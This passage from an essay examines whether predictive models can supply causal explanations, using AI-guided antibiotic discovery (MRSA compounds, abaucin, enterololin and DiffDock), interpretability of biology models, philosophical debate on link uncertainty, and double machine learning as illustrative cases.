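Removing A and then B hardly changes the score, but removing anything more brings it below 0.6. The rationale is therefore C–D–E. Real molecules have rings and branches, and can be trimmed in too many ways to try every one. The researchers used a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries many sequences of cuts and focuses on those that have led to high-scoring fragments so far. It may miss the smallest fragment, but it usually needs to examine only a small share of the possibilities.

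Compounds with the same rationale form a candidate class. In the laboratory tests, active compounds were more common in these classes. This is evidence that the rationales reflect something real, since arbitrary fragments would not have given this advantage.

A chemist can use a rationale more easily than a separate number for every atom, because she can look for the same structure in other molecules. But a rationale is weaker than the minimal explanations of Marques-Silva and Huang, which guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. Attaching a large group to C–D–E could still lower the score. The model also has to score fragments, and these scores may be unreliable because the fragments may look unlike any complete molecule in its training data.

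The rationale describes what the model responds to, but a core might predict activity for more than one reason. Penicillin and its relatives share a small ring that disables the enzymes bacteria use to build their cell walls, so a model that relied on this ring would be relying on the cause of the activity. In another family, the core might only be a convenient frame to which chemists had attached different active groups, and it would still predict activity. To tell the two cases apart, a chemist could make some versions of a compound that keep the core and change the rest, and others that change the core and keep the rest, then test them on bacteria.

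### What the compounds do to the bacterium

Bacteria pump protons out through their membrane. The protons' tendency to flow back in, called the *proton motive force*, powers essential tasks such as making ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy. Wong told the Broad Institute that there was "pretty strong evidence" that the new compounds kill bacteria by dissipating this force, without substantially damaging the membranes of human cells.

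This is a domain-level causal account, and the rationale search could not have supplied it. The networks had learned from chemical structures and from whether bacteria grew, so their training data contained nothing about protons or ATP. If the compounds had instead blocked an enzyme, the training labels and the rationale could have been the same.

A laboratory can test the account with a dye whose brightness changes when the voltage across the membrane collapses. If a compound killed bacteria while the voltage and the difference in acidity across the membrane both stayed normal, the account would be wrong. A dying cell loses its proton motive force whatever killed it, so the collapse can explain the death only if it happens before the cell dies.

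Experiments also had to establish whether the compounds could treat an infection. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish can fail in an animal, for example because the liver breaks it down. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, the new compounds reduced the number of bacteria, by a factor of about ten according to the Broad Institute. These results do not show that the compounds are safe or effective in people, but they would matter more to a doctor than the rationale or the finding about protons.

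### A model that proposed the target

A second group, led by Jon Stokes at McMaster University, has used AI at two stages of the search. Its first antibiotic, abaucin, kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often resists the usual drugs. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained a model on laboratory results and used it to search more than 6,500 compounds, many of them existing drugs. The model helped the group find abaucin, but its output did not show how the drug works.

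The group found that out by growing bacteria that resisted abaucin and looking for mutations in their DNA. The mutations were next to a gene for part of the *Lol system*, which carries proteins called lipoproteins from the bacterium's inner membrane to its outer one. Measurements of gene activity also suggested that abaucin disrupts this transport.

For the next antibiotic, enterololin, the group used AI to look for the cause instead. They wanted a drug against a type of *E. coli* that is common in people with inflammatory bowel disease. Most antibiotics also kill harmless gut bacteria, which can leave more room for the harmful ones. Catacutan, Tran and colleagues found enterololin by testing 10,747 compounds in the laboratory, without a predictive model (*Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, 2025).

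Gartrell and colleagues report that stopping a strain from a patient took 16 micrograms of enterololin per millilitre. They suspected that the drug had trouble getting through the outer membrane, so they added SPR741, a compound that loosens this membrane. With SPR741, 0.03 micrograms per millilitre was enough, about 500 times less. This supported their suspicion but did not show what the drug did once inside the bacterium.

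To find a likely target, they used DiffDock, a generative model trained on known structures of proteins with small molecules attached. DiffDock starts with the molecule in a random position and repeatedly moves, turns and bends it until it fits the protein. A second model estimates how reliable each resulting position is. DiffDock predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, the part of the Lol system that pulls lipoproteins out of the inner membrane.

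If the drug blocks LolCDE, it should harm *E. coli* both by depriving the outer membrane of lipoproteins it needs and by causing lipoproteins to build up in the inner membrane, where some of them are toxic.

This proposal is the model's output and is itself a claim about the bacterium, whereas a rationale is an explanation of a model. Researchers could test the claim without looking inside DiffDock or knowing why it predicted LolCDE.

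### Experiments that could have refuted it

A docking program can return a position even for a molecule that never attaches to the protein in reality, so the prediction was weak evidence by itself. The researchers checked it with several experiments, each of which could have gone against it:

- They grew bacteria that resisted enterololin and read their DNA. If LolCDE were not involved, the mutations would probably have been somewhere else. Most were in the genes for LolC and LolE, two of its parts.
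- They measured which genes became more or less active when they added the drug. A drug that damaged DNA, for example, would have switched on genes for repairing it. The changes instead fitted a disruption of lipoprotein transport.
- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target. If the drug worked through something else, this should have made little difference to its effect. The results again pointed to lipoprotein transport.

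No single experiment was conclusive. Bacteria can become resistant through a mutation outside the drug's target, such as one that helps them pump the drug out. A drug could also disrupt lipoprotein transport by acting on an earlier step, such as the attachment of fats to the proteins. But if this drug acted on an earlier step, resistance mutations in LolC and LolE would be a strange coincidence.

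The experiments support the proposed target better than they support the exact position that DiffDock predicted. An image of the drug attached to LolCDE would test the position more directly. Szewczyk, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Liganded LolCDE structures reveal a common substrate-LolE interaction guiding bacterial lipoprotein transport*, have already imaged LolCDE bound to several of the lipoproteins it normally transports, and found that all of them touched the same cleft in LolE. An image with enterololin could show whether the drug blocks these lipoproteins.

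The causal account may also explain why the drug spares most gut bacteria. According to Gartrell and colleagues, many bacteria outside the family of *E. coli* have a different transporter. In *A. baumannii*, a single protein called LolF replaces both LolC and LolE, and it is only 37 to 38% identical to either. A drug that fits LolCDE closely might not fit this version. But not every drug that acts on the Lol system is limited in this way, since fendiline works against both *E. coli* and *A. baumannii*.

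MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that finding the mechanism took months instead of the usual years. This does not show that such predictions are generally reliable. Stokes's group already knew the Lol system from its work on abaucin, and Gartrell and colleagues write that the group was looking for more drugs that act on that system. We cannot tell from one correct prediction about a familiar target how many wrong ones a laboratory would have to test with an unfamiliar drug.

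Enterololin also suppressed infections in mice when the researchers gave it with SPR741, and it left most of the mice's gut bacteria unharmed. Stokes hopes it will be ready for human trials within three years, Technology Networks reported.

### Looking for causes inside models of proteins and genes

Some researchers hope to find biological causes by examining the inside of a model that predicts well. They break the network's activity into features that people can label, using methods like those in the section on language models. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf reviewed the results in *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026) and found them mixed.

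Protein models have given the best results. ESM-2 is a network trained on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Researchers found features in it that correspond to binding sites, where other molecules attach, and to common structural patterns. Nobody had labelled these for the network, but the researchers recognised them because biologists already knew about such sites. A feature that marked an unknown site would suggest a new hypothesis, which a laboratory could test by altering the site and checking whether the protein still worked.

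Models of gene activity have done worse. Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells, and researchers hoped that the models' internal connections would show which genes control which others. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B. Cells with an active A then usually have an active B, so a model can use A to predict B. But if a laboratory switches off A and leaves C alone, B stays active.

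One study that Posner and colleagues describe found that the models' attention patterns reflected this kind of association rather than the true chains of control among genes. Another compared the models' predictions with the effects of altering genes in real cells and found that the models did no better than simpler methods. The second result counts more against using the models to find causes, because a model that had learned which genes control which should have predicted those effects better than the simpler methods did.

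Posner and colleagues conclude that better tools for looking inside a model will not help if the model has not learned the mechanism. They want researchers to build models out of reusable mechanisms from the start. This is mainly a proposal so far, and researchers would still need experiments because such a model can learn a false mechanism.

### Sullivan's link between a model and the world

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists need to understand a model to learn from it why something happens. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is a greater obstacle than the model's opacity.

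Her main comparison is with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the process continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule doesn't require a majority of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

The model gives a *how-possibly* explanation because it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. A *how-actually* explanation of a real city also needs evidence that people there move because of such preferences, and researchers found some of that evidence only years later. Whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, and in which programming language, makes no difference to the explanation. Sullivan thinks much of what we don't know about a neural network is similarly irrelevant.

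She supports this with three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One detects skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence that the appearance of a mole is linked to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It partly relies on earlier doctors' decisions to order tests, so it says less about why people fall ill.
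- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. It partly relies on grooming and on how people pose, so it does not explain where sexual orientation comes from, although its developers had presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth.

Since the opacity is the same and the understanding differs, Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the link.

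Abaucin seems to support this view, because researchers learned how it kills bacteria even though the model that identified it remained a black box. They needed evidence from mutations and gene activity, which a complete description of the network's weights would not have replaced.

### The objections

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman sides with Räz and Beisbart, who have criticised Sullivan's argument. They object that Schelling's rule is simple and known in advance, whereas nobody can state the rule that a trained network follows. The network may be right for the wrong reasons, as with pneumonia and asthma, and someone who doesn't know what it relies on may not notice. They also doubt that the link between a model and the phenomenon can be separated from how the model works, because a scientist has to know what a model relies on before looking for evidence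 that it is relying on the right things.

Sullivan's own examples support this last point. We can say the link is poor for the dating photographs only because researchers found that the network uses grooming. The new class of MRSA antibiotics supports it too, since chemists learned from the rationale which part of the molecule to investigate.

Abaucin is a harder case for the objectors, because nobody needed to know why the model picked it. They can reply that the understanding came from the experiments and not from the model, which only supplied the name of a compound. A chemist who found abaucin by luck could have run the same experiments and learned just as much.

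Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, makes this reply more precise by asking what it would take for a network to provide an explanation. The scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to use it, for example to work out what would happen in a slightly different case. Beisbart then writes out a network's prediction as an argument. For one of the MRSA compounds, it would be:

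1. The compound has this structure.
2. Whether a compound stops the bacteria depends on its structure in the way the network calculates.
3. So this compound stops the bacteria.

The conclusion follows, and a good record of predictions is a reason to believe the second premise. But that premise doesn't state a law, a cause or a mechanism. It might break down into statements that do, but someone who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether it does. Replacing it with "compounds with this core dissipate the proton motive force, and bacteria cannot live without it" gives an explanation, but this new premise comes from laboratory work.

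Beisbart discusses a network that does seem to contain an explanation. Lemos and colleagues trained it on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Posner and colleagues describe a study in which networks without these built-in assumptions predicted orbits accurately but did not learn Newton's mechanics.

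Networks can still help researchers find explanations. Beisbart distinguishes between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, and accepts that networks help with discovery. DiffDock's prediction gave researchers a reason to test LolCDE first, but their reason to believe that LolCDE was the target came from the mutations.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks both the problem and the comparison with Schelling need a different description. Schelling's model starts with an imagined mechanism, and the open question is whether it operates in the world. A machine learning model finds a pattern in data from the world, but we don't know which mechanism produced it. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. She regards such models as *phenomenological*, meaning they describe a regularity without giving its causes.

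Her description suits the antibiotics better than Sullivan's does. Once Wong and colleagues had tested their compounds, they had good evidence that the model's predictions were linked to real bacteria, but they still didn't know how compounds with the chemical core killed the cell. Calling this gap another missing link would make "link uncertainty" cover two different problems. Testing more compounds from the class would reduce doubts about the predictions but provide no evidence about protons.

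Sullivan now stresses the high-level features that a model relies on, rather than its inner details. A chemical core is a good example. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also accepts that scientists need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. This brings her closer to her critics, but she still compares machine learning models with highly idealised toy models, a comparison Jensen rejects.

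### Extracting causes from a predictive model

Buijsman looks for a more direct way to get from a model to a cause. Some methods summarise a network as a small set of equations that specify which variables depend on which others. Researchers then change a variable in the summary, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether both respond the same way. One team did this for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as it judged whether a price fell within a given range. Summaries with at most two intermediate steps matched the model's behaviour in 85% of cases.

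If the variables stand for things in the world, such as temperature or a chemical core, the equations can serve as a causal hypothesis. But Buijsman warns that this hypothesis is only a starting point, because it contains the model's mistakes. For example, equations extracted from the pneumonia model would leave out intensive care and imply that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The same thing could happen with a chemical core. Suppose that greasy compounds are more likely to kill bacteria, and that most compounds with a certain core happen to be greasy. In an invented library, the results might be:

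| | With the core | Without the core |
|---|---|---|
| Greasy | 16 of 80 active (20%) | 20 of 100 active (20%) |
| Not greasy | 1 of 20 active (5%) | 45 of 900 active (5%) |
| All | 17 of 100 active (17%) | 65 of 1,000 active (6.5%) |

Overall, compounds with the core are more than twice as likely to be active, so a model could learn to rely on the core. But among equally greasy compounds, the core makes no difference. Greasiness is a confounder, and a rationale consisting of this core would mislead chemists.

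*Double machine learning* is designed for such cases. Buijsman gives its simplest form as two equations:

y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

Here y is the outcome (activity), T is the suspected cause (the core), X is the confounder (greasiness), and E₁ and E₂ are random errors. We want to estimate θ, the effect of the core itself. One model predicts y from X and another predicts T from X. We then test whether the parts of y and T that greasiness doesn't predict are correlated. In the invented library they are not, so θ is zero. An ordinary predictive model skips the second equation, so its estimate of θ can be wrong.

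Buijsman's example from real research is about oil spills. Using this method, Cao and colleagues found that chemicals used to break up the oil make oil-eating microbes more numerous and more productive, which speeds up the oil's decay. They also found that the chemicals helped in salty water but did harm in water with little salt. Buijsman counts this as a causal explanation that machine learning helped to find. But the researchers had to start with a diagram of what could cause what, and the method can't correct for a confounder that is missing from the diagram.

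Other programs also try to learn the diagram from the data, and their results can be unstable. Buijsman describes one method that found a true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse arrow in 35. The method also included a false arrow in 95 runs, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that an arrow is right.

Buijsman's warning applies less strongly to antibiotics than to pneumonia. The pneumonia model learned from the hospital records of patients whose doctors had chosen their care. Wong and colleagues' training data came from interventions. They added each compound to bacteria themselves, so there is little doubt that the active compounds stopped the bacteria from growing. A confounder can only mislead them about which property of a compound was responsible, and they can test that with further interventions. In the invented library, a chemist could make more compounds that have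 the core but are not greasy. If only about 5% of them stopped the bacteria, she would know that the core was not the reason.
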